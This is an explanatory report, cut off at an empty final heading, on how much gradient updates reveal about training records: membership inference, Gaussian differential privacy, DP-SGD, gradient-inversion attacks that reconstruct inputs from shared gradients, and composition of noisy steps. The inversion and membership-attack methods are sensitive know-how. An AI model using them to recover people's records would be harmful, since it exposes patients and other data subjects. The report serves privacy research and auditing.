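# How Much Gradient Updates Reveal About Training Data, in Convex Models and in Deep Networks

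## What does it mean for a training run to leak an example?

Gradient descent is the standard way to fit a machine-learning model to data. A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them a little at a time until the formula's predictions come close to a set of known examples. Each change depends on the examples, so the finished parameters carry traces of them. These traces can cause harm because the examples are often records about people. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2018) note in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* that learning someone's record was in the patient group of a health study could reveal a medical condition.

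How much of a trace a training example leaves depends heavily on the shape of the function that training minimises and on how much of the training process an outsider can see.

### One parameter and three patients

Suppose a clinic predicts a patient's response y to a dose x with the formula y = wx, which has a single parameter w. It holds three records, written (x, y): (1, 2), (2, 3) and (1, 1). The last one belongs to Alice. The *loss* on a record measures how badly the current w predicts it; here, take half the squared error, ½(wx − y)². The *gradient* is the slope of the loss as the parameter changes, which works out as (wx − y)x. One step of gradient descent averages the gradients and moves w a short way in the opposite direction:

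new w = old w − η × (average gradient)

η is the step size. With w starting at 0 and η = 0.1, the three gradients are −2, −6 and −1. Their average is −3, so the first step moves w to 0.3. The next step moves it to 0.54, and after many steps it settles at 1.5. Without Alice's record, the same procedure moves w to 0.4, then 0.7, and w settles at 1.6. Each value along the way is an *iterate*, the model's parameters after a given step.

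Averaging the gradient over a large dataset at every step is too slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random set of examples, a *mini-batch*, at each step. One pass through the data is an epoch. Alice's record directly affects only the steps whose batch contains it, but it indirectly affects every later iterate, because each step starts from the result of the previous one.

### Convex and non-convex losses

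A loss is *convex* if its graph never rises above the straight line segment between any two of its points. For a differentiable loss, this is equivalent to the graph lying on or above all its tangents: f(u) ≥ f(v) + ∇f(v)·(u − v) for any u and v, where ∇f is the gradient. Every local minimum of a convex loss is a global one. A *strongly convex* loss also curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere, which adds a term (γ/2)‖u − v‖² to the right-hand side of the inequality for some γ > 0.

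Two further conditions limit how abruptly the parameters can change during training. A loss is *L-Lipschitz* if its gradient is never longer than L, which limits how much any one example can contribute to an update. It is *β-smooth* if the gradient changes by at most β times the distance the parameters move.

These conditions limit how much one gradient step can change the distance between two parameter settings. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) collects the standard facts. If the loss is convex and β-smooth, and the step size η is no more than 2/β, the step is *contractive*, meaning it never moves the two settings further apart. If the loss is also strongly convex and the step size is slightly smaller, each step shrinks the gap by at least a fixed fraction. If the loss is only smooth, a step can stretch the gap by a factor of up to 1 + ηβ. The clinic's loss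 is strongly convex. Each step on the three records takes w to 0.8w + 0.3, so the gap between any two starting values shrinks by a fifth.

Logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome, is the usual convex example. With the outcome y coded as +1 or −1, its loss is log(1 + e^(−y w·x)). This loss is convex, and it is also Lipschitz and smooth if the inputs x have bounded length. Adding a penalty λ‖w‖² on large parameters makes it strongly convex with γ = 2λ. *Data Depth as a Risk* (2025) contains a proof.

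The loss of a neural network is generally not convex, and a two-layer network with one hidden unit, v·tanh(ux), shows why. Flipping the signs of both u and v leaves every prediction unchanged, so (u, v) and (−u, −v) have equal loss. Halfway between them is (0, 0), where the network predicts zero for every input. If the trained network has lower loss than one that always predicts zero, the loss at the midpoint is higher than at either end. The graph of the loss then rises above the straight line between the two ends, so the loss is not convex. Bigger networks have many more symmetries of this kind.

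### The membership game

Researchers measure leakage with a guessing game called *membership inference*. Someone runs the same training procedure either with or without Alice's record, and an observer who sees the output guesses whether the record was included.

In the strict version of the game, the observer knows the training algorithm, all the other records, and Alice's record, but not whether hers was included in training. A guarantee against this observer also covers any observer who knows less. Yeom and colleagues define a milder game, in which a coin toss decides whether the record comes from the training set or from the general population. Their score is therefore an average over records, whereas the strict game concerns the worst record in the worst dataset. The average can be low even when a few unusual people's records are easy to detect.

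The observer's *true positive rate* (TPR) is how often they say "in" when Alice was in, and their *false positive rate* (FPR) is how often they say "in" when she was not. Neither means much alone, since an observer who always says "in" scores 100% on both. The complete description is the *trade-off curve*, which gives, for each false positive rate α, the smallest share of true members that a test can miss. If the output contains no information about Alice, the curve is 1 − α, and no test does better than random guessing. The end of the curve with few false positives matters most, because that is where an observer can name someone as a member and probably be right.

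*Differential privacy* puts a limit on this curve. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set E of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

If E is the set of outputs that lead the observer to say "in", the formula becomes TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an observer with a 1% false positive rate can detect Alice at most 2.7% of the time. With ε = 8, the multiplier e^ε is about 3,000, so the formula allows almost any detection rate at that false positive rate.

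Dong, Roth and Su (2019) proposed a version of differential privacy with one parameter, μ, in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*. It guarantees that detecting Alice is at least as hard as telling whether a single random draw came from a standard normal distribution or from the same distribution shifted by μ. In symbols, TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The table uses values from *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026).

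| μ | Highest possible detection rate at a 1% false positive rate | Equivalent ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 2 |
| 1 | 9.2% | 4.4 |
| 1.5 | 20.4% | 7.1 |
| 2 | 37.2% | 10 |

Dong and colleagues regard μ = 0.5 as reasonably private, μ = 1 as borderline, and μ = 3 as basically non-private. At μ = 3, an observer can keep both its false positive rate and its false negative rate to about 7%.

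The two right-hand columns are not interchangeable, because a single (ε, δ) pair keeps only part of the information in μ. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, describe a training run whose exact curve limits detection to 61% at a 10% false positive rate. That run's ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ alone guarantees only that detection stays below 99.95%. They find that μ describes this kind of training almost perfectly. But the bound from μ can be loose for procedures whose noise is not Gaussian, according to *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026).

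### Adding noise

The clinic uses every record at every step, so its training involves no randomness. An observer who knows the other two records can tell from the first iterate whether Alice was included, because it is 0.3 if she was and 0.4 if she wasn't. Private training therefore adds noise, and the amount it needs depends on the *sensitivity*, the most that changing one example can alter an update. Dong and colleagues prove that adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to a number with sensitivity Δ gives exactly μ = Δ/s. Alice's presence moves the first iterate by 0.1. If the clinic adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and publishes only that iterate, then μ = 1, and the observer's best detection rate at 1% false positives falls from 100% to about 9%.

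But a patient with a more extreme response than Alice's could produce a gradient of any size, so the clinic's squared loss has no finite sensitivity. Theorists usually avoid this by assuming a Lipschitz loss. *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Altschuler and Talwar, 2022) studies a form of *noisy SGD*. Each step averages the gradients of a random batch, adds Gaussian noise, and updates the parameters. If the parameters have left a fixed bounded region, the step then moves them to the nearest point in it.

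For neural networks nobody has a useful limit on gradient length in advance, so the standard algorithm imposes one. This is *DP-SGD*, in the form that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, gave it. Each step goes as follows:

1. Pick each example for the batch independently, with a small probability.
2. Compute every picked example's gradient separately, and shorten any that is longer than a threshold C to length C.
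3. Add the shortened gradients together, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC, and divide by the expected batch size.
4. Move the parameters against the result.

Suppose the clinic sets C = 2 and σ = 2 and uses all three patients. The gradients −2, −6 and −1 become −2, −2 and −1. Adding or removing one patient now shifts the sum by at most 2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 4, so one step guarantees μ = 0.5 for every patient. Alice's gradient has length 1, so her own μ for this step is 0.25. If the comparison instead replaces Alice with another patient, the sum can shift by up to 4 and the guarantee weakens to μ = 1. Papers differ on which comparison they use, so their numbers can differ by a factor of two for the same algorithm. Using a random batch lowers the leakage of a step further, since Alice may not be in it.

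Private training adds noise at every step. Adding noise once, to the final parameters, would be simpler, but Abadi and colleagues rejected this option. In general, nobody has a tight account of how the final parameters depend on any one example, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model. Adding noise at every step requires working out how much all the steps leak together. The usual tool is *composition*, which adds up the leakage of every step, assuming the observer sees them all.

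### Who sees what

The *full-sequence observer* sees every iterate and can compute every update by subtracting each iterate from the next. Such an observer can exist in federated learning, where phones or hospitals keep their data, compute updates locally and send them to a server that returns a new shared model each round. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) notes that these systems inherently disclose intermediate updates. A developer who publishes checkpoints from the middle of training also reveals some of the iterates.

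More often, an observer sees only the last iterate. Researchers call this the hidden state setting. The *final-model observer* is anyone who downloads released weights or extracts them from a phone that runs the model locally, a possibility Abadi and colleagues had in mind when they designed their protection.

An observer who sees only outputs, such as a customer who submits inputs to an online service and receives predictions, has the least information. In the clinic example, outputs reveal as much as the parameters, because a query at x = 1 returns w. For a network with billions of parameters, a query reveals far less than the weights do.

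The outputs are computed from the final weights, which are one entry in the full sequence. Dong and colleagues prove, for their definition, that processing a result further can never make Alice easier to detect, so leakage can only fall or stay level from the full sequence to the final weights to the outputs. Composition doesn't show how much it falls, because it gives the same bound for all three. In *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)*, Ye and Shokri (2022) call composition's assumption that an attacker sees every intermediate model unrealistic, and they show that for strongly convex losses the final model's leakage can be much smaller than that bound.

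### Proofs and attacks

The rest of this report covers what mathematicians have proved for convex losses and which of those results hold for deep networks. With a convex loss, the leakage of the full sequence keeps growing with the length of training, but Altschuler and Talwar show that the final model's leakage levels off if training stays within a bounded region. Deep networks have non-convex losses, and a step may push two runs apart. Altschuler and Talwar wrote that convexity "appears to be essential" to their kind of result, and they were unsure whether any extension to non-convex losses is true.

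The true leakage of a training procedure is determined by the best possible test on the worst possible dataset and example. A proof gives an upper bound on this leakage that applies to any observer, whatever their computing power or outside knowledge, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. An attack gives a lower bound. For example, if an attack detects a record 20% of the time at a 1% false positive rate, then, ignoring δ and sampling error, ε is at least ln 20, or about 3, and μ is at least about 1.5.

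A *privacy audit* is a systematic attack of this sort. The auditor plants a *canary*, an example or gradient chosen to be easy to detect, such as a mislabelled image. In the simplest design, they train many times with the canary and many times without it, count the errors of the best test they can devise to tell the two cases apart, and use that count to calculate a lower bound on the leakage, allowing for chance. A weak result is hard to interpret because a better test may exist. If the proved upper bound is far above the audited lower bound, either the proof is loose or the attack is poor, and comparing the two bounds doesn't show which. If the lower bound is above the proved upper bound, the code or the proof contains a mistake. Annamalai and colleagues report that researchers have found bugs in implementations of DP-SGD, some by reading the code and some with automated tests.

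## How much do updates reveal when no noise is added?

Without noise, an update is an exact calculation on the records in its batch. If the model is logistic regression and the batch holds one record, an observer can recover that record from the update. Larger batches make this harder only if the observer doesn't know the other records, and they offer much less protection if the model is a neural network.

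### A batch of one

Logistic regression usually has a bias, an extra parameter b that the model adds to the weighted sum of its inputs. The predicted probability of a "yes" is p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s = w·x + b is the score. Write y as 1 for yes and 0 for no, which gives the same loss as the ±1 coding. The slope of the loss with respect to the score is p − y. The score itself changes at rate x as w changes and at rate 1 as b changes, so

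gradient for w = (p − y)x

gradient for b = p − y

The weight gradient is the input multiplied by the bias gradient. Suppose x = (2, −1), y = 1 and the model predicts p = 0.5. Then the bias gradient is p − y = −0.5 and the weight gradient is (−1, 0.5). Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (2, −1), the exact input. The sign of the bias gradient also reveals the label, because p always lies between 0 and 1, so p − y is negative only when y = 1.

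An observer usually sees the update, which is the gradient times −η, but η cancels in the division. Clipping multiplies the whole gradient by one factor, which also cancels, so clipping without noise would not protect the record here. If the model has no bias parameter, the observer cannot divide, but an unclipped gradient still nearly reveals x. The observer knows w, and p depends only on w and x, so they can narrow the length of x to at most two values. At w = 0, for example, p is 0.5 and x is exactly twice as long as the gradient. The sign of x remains unknown, because a record x with y = 1 and a record −x with y = 0 produce the same gradient. *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably* (Wang, Lee and Lei, 2023) credits the division trick to a 2018 paper by Phong and colleagues, who noticed it for a single artificial neuron.

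### Averaging over a batch

If the batch also contains a second record, (0, 3), with the same y = 1 and p = 0.5, that record's weight gradient is (0, −1.5) and its bias gradient is −0.5. The average weight gradient is then (−0.5, −0.5) and the average bias gradient is −0.5. Dividing the first by the second gives (1, 1), which is the midpoint of the two records and not either person's data. Infinitely many pairs of records have the same midpoint, so this one gradient isn't enough to determine which pair was in the batch.

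In linear regression on the full dataset, later updates soon stop giving the observer new information. The clinic's average gradient at w is 2w − 3, where 2 is the average of x² over the three patients and 3 is the average of xy. An observer can work out both numbers from the first two updates, and later updates add nothing. With many inputs, the observer can likewise learn only the average of yx and the average of the matrix xxᵀ, which lists the products of every pair of inputs. Many different datasets share those averages. Logistic regression has no such short summary because p is a nonlinear function of x, so later updates can keep giving the observer new equations.

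The strict observer in the membership game, who knows every record but Alice's, can still work out hers. The three values of x² add up to 6 and the other two patients account for 5, which leaves 1 for Alice. The values of xy add up to 9 and the other two account for 8, which also leaves 1. Alice's record is therefore (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and since a dose can't be negative, it must be (1, 1). Noiseless training has no finite ε or μ against this observer.

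### Other people's records as noise

Real observers often know much less. In *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy*, Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci (2023) analysed an observer who knows the model's parameters and the population the records come from, but not which other records are in the batch. To this observer the rest of the batch is random, so its contribution to the average gradient acts like noise even though none was added.

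How much does it hide? Let the batch have n records and the model d parameters. The average of n random gradients is roughly Gaussian, by the central limit theorem, with a spread proportional to 1/√n. Putting Alice's gradient in one of the n places moves the centre by about 1/n of the distance between her gradient and a typical one. Measure that distance in units of the gradients' own spread in each direction, and call its square K. The shift is then about √(K/n) standard deviations, which is the μ of the trade-off curve. K adds up over the parameters. If each of them contributes about 1, then K is about d and

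μ ≈ √(d/n)

The paper's full formula for one noiseless step is μ = (d + (2n − 1)K) / (n√(2d + 4nK)), which with K = d simplifies to √(2d/(2n + 1)). A model with d = 650 trainable parameters and a batch of n = 500 has μ = 1.14. Reducing the batch to 50 raises μ to 3.6, which gives practically no privacy. A model with a million parameters would need a batch of about 770,000 to bring μ back to 1.14.

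Leemann and colleagues call the resulting guarantee *μ-Gaussian membership inference privacy*. It uses the same curve as Gaussian differential privacy but is weaker, because it averages over records and batches drawn from the population. Any procedure with μ-Gaussian differential privacy also has this property, but the reverse is false, as the clinic example shows. The formula also needs an upper limit on K, which is large for a person with a very unusual gradient. Without a limit, there may always be someone whose presence visibly distorts the average.

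Leemann and colleagues turned their analysis into an attack and ran it on noiseless training. On simulated gradients whose distribution the attacker knew, the attack matched the predicted curve. On real gradients from three small models, including the 650-parameter last layer of an image classifier, the attacker had to estimate the gradients' mean and covariance from sample data, and the attack did worse than predicted. The covariance matrix for a million parameters has a trillion entries, so the formula's large values of μ for large models describe an ideal attacker better than a practical one.

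They also let the attacker watch five steps. If each step gave independent evidence, μ would have risen from 1.14 to 2.54, but the attack improved only a little on the image data and hardly at all on the other two datasets. They attribute this to consecutive updates changing the model so little that the average gradients are nearly the same each time. Adding up the leakage of every step can therefore overstate what this weaker attacker gains from watching more steps.

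Averaging also doesn't hide traits that the whole batch shares. Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients In Machine Learning*, considered a phone or hospital whose records share a sensitive feature, and tried to infer that feature from the gradient. Larger batches made the inference easier, because the individual differences cancelled and the common feature remained. On census data, an attacker with only 100 sample records of their own reached an AUROC of 0.92, meaning the attack ranked a random batch with the feature above a random batch without it 92% of the time. Watching more rounds made the attacker more confident.

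### One gradient from a neural network

The first layer of a neural network often consists of many neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a bias and applies an *activation function*. The common ReLU activation leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For a single example x, the gradient for neuron j's weights is c_j·x and the gradient for its bias is c_j, where c_j is the slope of the loss with respect to that neuron's sum, bias included. This is the logistic-regression formula with c_j in place of p − y. But a layer of 1,000 neurons gives 1,000 such pairs of gradients, and c_j is zero for any example that gives neuron j a negative sum. If only one example in the batch gives a neuron a positive sum, dividing that neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient recovers the example exactly, however large the batch is.

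A neuron can isolate an example only if a flat boundary separates it from all the others, which rules out examples that lie in the middle of the batch. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack that gets around this limit. The attacker recovers an outer example and its label, computes that example's contribution to the gradient, and subtracts it. Some neurons that two examples had activated are then left with only one, and the process repeats. An attacker who only observed an honestly trained network recovered 94–100% of batches of up to 128 ImageNet photographs from a single gradient. The method needs a fully connected first layer with ReLU activation. A dishonest server that adjusts the first layer to suit the attack recovers more than 90% of batches of several hundred.

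Wang and colleagues proved a result that doesn't rely on finding neurons with a single active example. Their basic network has one hidden layer of m neurons with random weights w₁, …, w_m, and its output is the average of the activations σ(w_j·x). It has had no training at all. The gradient for the output weight on neuron j is proportional to

g(w_j) = Σᵢ rᵢ σ(w_j·xᵢ)

where rᵢ is the prediction error on example i. In a wide network no single neuron affects rᵢ much, so the errors are practically constants. One gradient then contains the values of a single function g at m random points, and the observer knows the points.

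An observer can estimate a function's derivatives from enough of its values. Wang and colleagues multiply each g(w_j) by a particular polynomial in w_j and average over the neurons, which by a standard identity (Stein's lemma) gives the average derivative of g. The first derivative is a weighted sum of the inputs xᵢ, the same kind of mixture that a linear model reveals. The second is a weighted sum of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ, which many different sets of inputs can produce. The third is a weighted sum of three-way products xᵢ⊗xᵢ⊗xᵢ, which can be split up in only one way if the inputs are linearly independent, so the observer can recover every input in the batch.

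If σ is linear, its second and third derivatives are zero, and the gradient contains only Σ rᵢxᵢ. If σ is quadratic, the observer can recover nothing beyond Σ rᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ. The result therefore needs an activation whose average third or fourth derivative isn't zero, such as ReLU, tanh or sigmoid. It also needs linearly independent inputs, scaled to length 1. Write q for the number of values in an input. The batch can hold at most about q^(1/4) examples, up to constants and logarithms, and the hidden layer must be wider than about q, by a factor that grows as the inputs get closer to being linearly dependent. The reconstruction error then shrinks like √(q/m), and the observer recovers labels of ±1 exactly. A 32 × 32 colour image has q = 3,072, whose fourth root is about 7, so the theorem covers only small batches. The paper's main experiments used two synthetic examples and 5,000 neurons.

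Wang and colleagues conclude that linear models and neural networks differ fundamentally in how vulnerable they are. They conjecture that privacy analyses for convex functions, including the one by Altschuler and Talwar, might not extend to neural networks. Their theorem supports this only indirectly, because it concerns one noiseless gradient, whereas Altschuler and Talwar bound what a final model reveals after many noisy steps. And the privacy guarantee for a single noisy step depends only on sensitivity, so it holds for any network.

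They calculate that Gaussian noise of constant size on every coordinate would barely affect the reconstruction. This doesn't contradict the point above, because DP-SGD would add far more noise. It scales its noise to the length of the clipped gradient, and their gradient's length grows like √m because it has m coordinates of ordinary size. The linear model's protection doesn't come from convexity, since logistic regression is also convex and its update on a batch of one reveals everything.

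### Recovering images in practice

A theorem about what a gradient determines doesn't guarantee that anyone can compute it. Most attempts on realistic networks follow *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019). The attacker starts with a random image and label, computes their gradient, and adjusts them step by step until that gradient matches the real one. The attack recovered near-perfect images, and also sentences from a language model, which surprised people who had thought gradients safe to share. Zhu and colleagues replaced ReLU with sigmoid activations because the method needs second derivatives, removed the strides from their image network, and used randomly initialised weights throughout. These conditions made the attack easier, but it still worked only for batches of up to 8 and images of up to 64 × 64 pixels.

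Later researchers improved the method and found its limits. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) proves that matching gets harder as the gradients of different inputs become more alike. These gradients are more alike in a well-trained model than in an untrained one, and in a batch where many examples share a label. Bigger batches and higher resolutions also weaken the attack.

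*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) tests gradient matching against modern image classifiers and object detectors. The attacker follows the training protocol, sees a client's update and already knows the labels. The paper concludes that reconstructing images this way is improbable in modern configurations, even with a batch of one. The attack failed on all three object detectors when clients trained in the usual mode, but YOLOv8-nano became vulnerable when clients trained in inference mode.

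Their conclusion is narrower than it may sound. They left out attackers who have a generative model of the client's kind of data, and they acknowledge that such attackers can do much better. They also left out attacks that solve for the input directly, such as Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's. The image networks they tested lack the initial fully connected ReLU layer that these direct attacks exploit. An attack can also fail because of how it is implemented. For YOLOv8-nano, the quantity that the attacker minimises varied by only about 10⁻¹⁰ along the way to the true image, so an attack in ordinary single-precision arithmetic failed only because of rounding.

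Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot project in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The national privacy authority concluded that the shared weights could expose patient data through gradient inversion, and the project did not continue. The providers' model used tables of patient data, and Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered a complete batch of 64 tabular records, so the evidence on photographs is little reassurance here.

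### What any accurate learner must reveal

The final-model observer sees no gradients, but for some convex problems this does little to protect the training data, because any sufficiently accurate model reveals some of it, whichever algorithm produced the model.

In *stochastic convex optimisation*, a learner receives n records drawn at random from an unknown population and looks for parameters whose average loss over that population is within κ of the best possible. The learner needs about 1/κ² records if the loss is convex and Lipschitz and the parameters stay in a bounded region, but about 1/κ are enough if the loss is also strongly convex.

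Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, used a variant of the membership game to measure how much a trained model reveals. For each place in the training set, two records are drawn and a coin toss decides which one goes in. An observer then sees all the pairs and the trained model. The *conditional mutual information* is the number of bits of information the model gives about the coin tosses. Each toss accounts for at most one bit, so this roughly counts the records that the observer could identify. Attias and colleagues construct a problem on which every learner with error κ reveals on the order of 1/κ² bits for some population, and a strongly convex problem on which it reveals on the order of 1/κ.

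They also show that the leaked information identifies individual people. An observer who knows the population can identify on the order of 1/κ² members of the training set while keeping the probability of wrongly naming even one outsider arbitrarily low. The learner needs a number of records of the same order, so a learner that uses no more data than necessary exposes a constant fraction of it. A learner with more data can leave the surplus unused, and the unused records leak nothing.

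The first theorem uses a simple problem in which each record z is a list of d numbers, all either 1/√d or −1/√d. The loss is −θ·z, where θ is a parameter vector of length at most 1, so it is linear in θ and therefore convex. The best θ points along the population average, and a natural learner points it along the sample average instead. Suppose n = 100, d = 50,000 and the population average is close to zero. Any two records are then almost perpendicular, so the sum of the 100 has length about 10, and each record's product θ·z with the trained parameters is about 1/10. For a fresh record, θ·z is random with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d, or about 0.0045. A cut-off at 0.05 therefore separates training records from fresh ones almost perfectly. Attias and colleagues prove that no cleverer learner avoids this, provided d is at least of the order of n² log n.

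Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in ℓp Stochastic Convex Optimization*, located the boundary more precisely. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the best error a learner can guarantee is of the order of 1/√n. A learner with differential privacy at a fixed ε can guarantee only about 1/√n + √d/n, ignoring logarithms. The two rates separate once the number of parameters, d, exceeds the number of records, n. Voitovych and colleagues prove that there is a problem on which every learner whose error falls between these rates is traceable, again for on the order of 1/κ² records. Their proof needs d to exceed n only by a modest factor, whereas Attias and colleagues needed n² log n. Apart from a logarithmic gap at the boundary, a learner on this problem can either accept the private error rate and expose nobody, or do better and expose a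 constant fraction of the data it needs.

The p in ℓp sets how we measure the length of parameter vectors, with p = 2 the Euclidean case. The sharp divide holds for p from 1 to 2, although at p = 1 the learner must be slightly more accurate before the traceable fraction becomes constant. For p above 2, accurate learners still expose on the order of 1/κ^p records, but nobody knows the lowest error a private learner can achieve, so the two thresholds may not coincide.

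The pattern isn't universal. In the standard theory of classification, at most about V log² n of the n training records are traceable, which is a tiny share when n is large. Here V is the *VC dimension*, a measure of how complicated the allowed classifiers are. Yet some simple classes, such as classifiers that test whether a number is above a cut-off, have no differentially private learner at all. The lower bounds for convex problems are worst-case results, so a particular logistic regression with few inputs and many patients may leak far less. But the bounds rule out any general theorem that accurate convex training is private without noise.

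### A network trained to the end

*Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Vardi and Safran, 2024) proved that a membership attack works on a non-convex model, a two-layer ReLU network trained on a yes-or-no task until it classifies every training example correctly. After that, the logistic loss keeps falling as the parameters grow. Earlier theorists showed that, in the limit of very small steps, the direction of the parameters approaches a stationary point of the problem of finding the smallest parameters that give every training example an output with the correct sign and an absolute value of at least 1. At such a point, the parameters are a weighted sum of gradients from the examples *on the margin*, meaning those whose output has the smallest absolute value, m, in the training set.

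The attack also needs the inputs to be nearly orthogonal. If each input has q values and squared length of order q, the inner product of any two different inputs must be much smaller than q/n. Smorodinsky and colleagues show that every training example then lies on the margin, so the network's output on it is exactly m or −m. The output on a fresh example is much closer to zero, because the output on x is a combination of the inner products of x with the training inputs. These are all small unless x was in the training set, in which case one of them is the inner product of x with itself, which is large.

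The observer runs a suspected record through the network and checks whether the output is close to ±m. This doesn't require seeing the weights or knowing m in advance. If the observer has a few candidates and knows that at least one was in the training set, the largest output among them is m.

Near-orthogonality is a demanding condition. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, it requires the number of training examples, n, to be well below √q, which is about 55 for a 32 × 32 colour image. Smorodinsky and colleagues tested how far they could relax it by training networks with 10,000 hidden neurons on 20 examples from a mixture of two Gaussians. The theory would require q to be at least 400. Even at q = 100, nearly all fresh examples fell below the margin, and at q = 20 about 80% did. For a single input value (q = 1), they prove a result closer to reconstruction. Under further assumptions,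 an observer who has the weights and knows m can produce a finite list of numbers, at least a quarter of which are training examples.

The two membership attacks, on the linear problem and on the ReLU network, rely on the same geometry. When there are many more dimensions than records, each record points in its own direction, and a model that has fitted a record keeps a detectable component in that direction. Attias and colleagues prove their result for every accurate learner, on a problem they chose for its difficulty. The result of Smorodinsky and colleagues holds for one training method but allows any labels, even random ones, so it applies even if the network has learned nothing useful.

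The attack on the ReLU network can also work on convex models. If a linear classifier's training inputs are exactly orthogonal and its labels are ±1, the smallest weight vector that gives every example an output of at least 1 with the correct sign is w = Σ yᵢxᵢ/‖xᵢ‖². With these weights, the classifier outputs exactly ±1 on each training example and 0 on any input orthogonal to all of them. Logistic regression has a convex loss, and without a penalty on large weights, its weights approach this same direction when trained for long enough, so the attack would work on it too.

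## How much does the full sequence of noisy updates leak?

Once the trainer adds noise to every update, the full-sequence observer can no longer solve for Alice's record. Each update still gives them weak evidence about whether she was in the dataset, which accumulates during training.

### One noisy step

Bok, Su and Altschuler (2024), in *Shifted Interpolation for Differential Privacy*, set out the standard calculation for noisy gradient descent on the full dataset. This is noisy SGD with all n records in every batch. The step size is η, and the noise on the average gradient has standard deviation σ. (In DP-SGD, σ is a multiple of the clipping length C instead.)

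Suppose two datasets of n records differ only in that one contains Alice's record where the other contains someone else's. The sensitivity of a single gradient, L, is the greatest possible distance between two records' gradients at the same parameters. For a Lipschitz loss, L is twice the Lipschitz constant, because two gradients of maximum length can point in opposite directions.

The strict observer sees the iterate before the step. From it they can calculate where the step would land without noise, once for the dataset with Alice and once for the dataset without her. These two points are at most ηL/n apart. The iterate after the step is one of the two points plus noise with standard deviation ησ. Only its position along the line through the two points matters, because the noise in other directions has the same distribution either way. Measured along this line in units of ησ, the observer's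 problem is to tell whether a number came from a standard normal distribution or from the same distribution shifted by at most

c = (ηL/n) / (ησ) = L/(nσ)

This is exactly the test that defines Gaussian differential privacy, so one step has μ = c. The step size cancels.

### Many noisy steps

After t steps the observer has t such numbers. In the worst case, each has mean c if Alice was in the dataset and mean 0 if she wasn't. The best test adds them up, because the likelihood ratio between the two cases depends only on the sum. With Alice, the sum has mean ct. Its standard deviation is √t in both cases, so dividing by √t turns it into a standard normal draw with a possible shift of

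μ = c√t = (L/(nσ))√t

The steps aren't independent, since the noise in one step changes the parameters at which the next step computes its gradients. The composition theorem that Dong and colleagues proved still applies, because the limit c holds at every step whatever the earlier iterates were. The total evidence therefore can't exceed that of t independent tests with shift c. If the limits vary from step to step, the combined μ is √(c₁² + c₂² + …).

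The square root makes a large difference in practice. Adding up the ε of each step, the crudest form of composition, gives totals far above 10,000 for accurate neural networks, according to Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) in *Adversary Instantiation*. Better accounting of the same training runs gives values below 10.

Improving the bound c√t requires further assumptions about the loss or the observer. Suppose each record z has the linear loss −z·θ, where θ is the parameter vector, so its gradient is −z at every step. If Alice's z and her replacement's are a distance L apart, every step shifts the observer's number by exactly c, and the sum reaches μ = c√t exactly. Linear losses are convex, so convexity doesn't help against this observer. Strong convexity doesn't help either, because adding the same penalty λ‖θ‖² to every record's loss makes the loss strongly convex but moves both landing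 points equally, leaving the distance between them unchanged.

### A run with c = 0.1

Suppose a hospital trains on n = 10,000 records with L = 2 and σ = 0.002, so L/(nσ) = 0.1. The table gives the best detection rates the full-sequence observer can achieve.

| Steps | μ | Detection at a 1% false positive rate | Detection at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.3% | 0.14% |
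| 100 | 1 | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| 400 | 2 | 37.2% | 13.8% |
| 900 | 3 | 75.0% | 46.4% |
| 10,000 | 10 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

A single update reveals almost nothing to the observer. After 10,000 updates, an observer with a 1% false positive rate would fail to detect Alice in only about one in a hundred trillion runs. To keep μ at 1 for 10,000 steps, the hospital would have to reduce c to 0.01 by using ten times as much noise or ten times as many records. Because μ grows without limit as updates accumulate, a long enough run exposes her at any fixed amount of noise.

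### Why the shape of the loss doesn't matter

The only property of the loss that the derivation used is that replacing one record changes the average gradient by at most L/n. Clipping guarantees this for any loss, convex or not, with L = 2C, so the bound applies unchanged to a deep network.

A non-convex loss can drive two training runs apart from a tiny initial difference, but this doesn't help the full-sequence observer, who sees where each step starts. At each step, they compare two possible updates from the same known point, and they have already counted the evidence from earlier steps. A later contractive step may shrink the effect of Alice's record on the parameters, but this doesn't hinder the observer, who has already seen the update in which the effect appeared. Convexity can make a great difference for the final-model observer, who never saw that update.

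### Random batches

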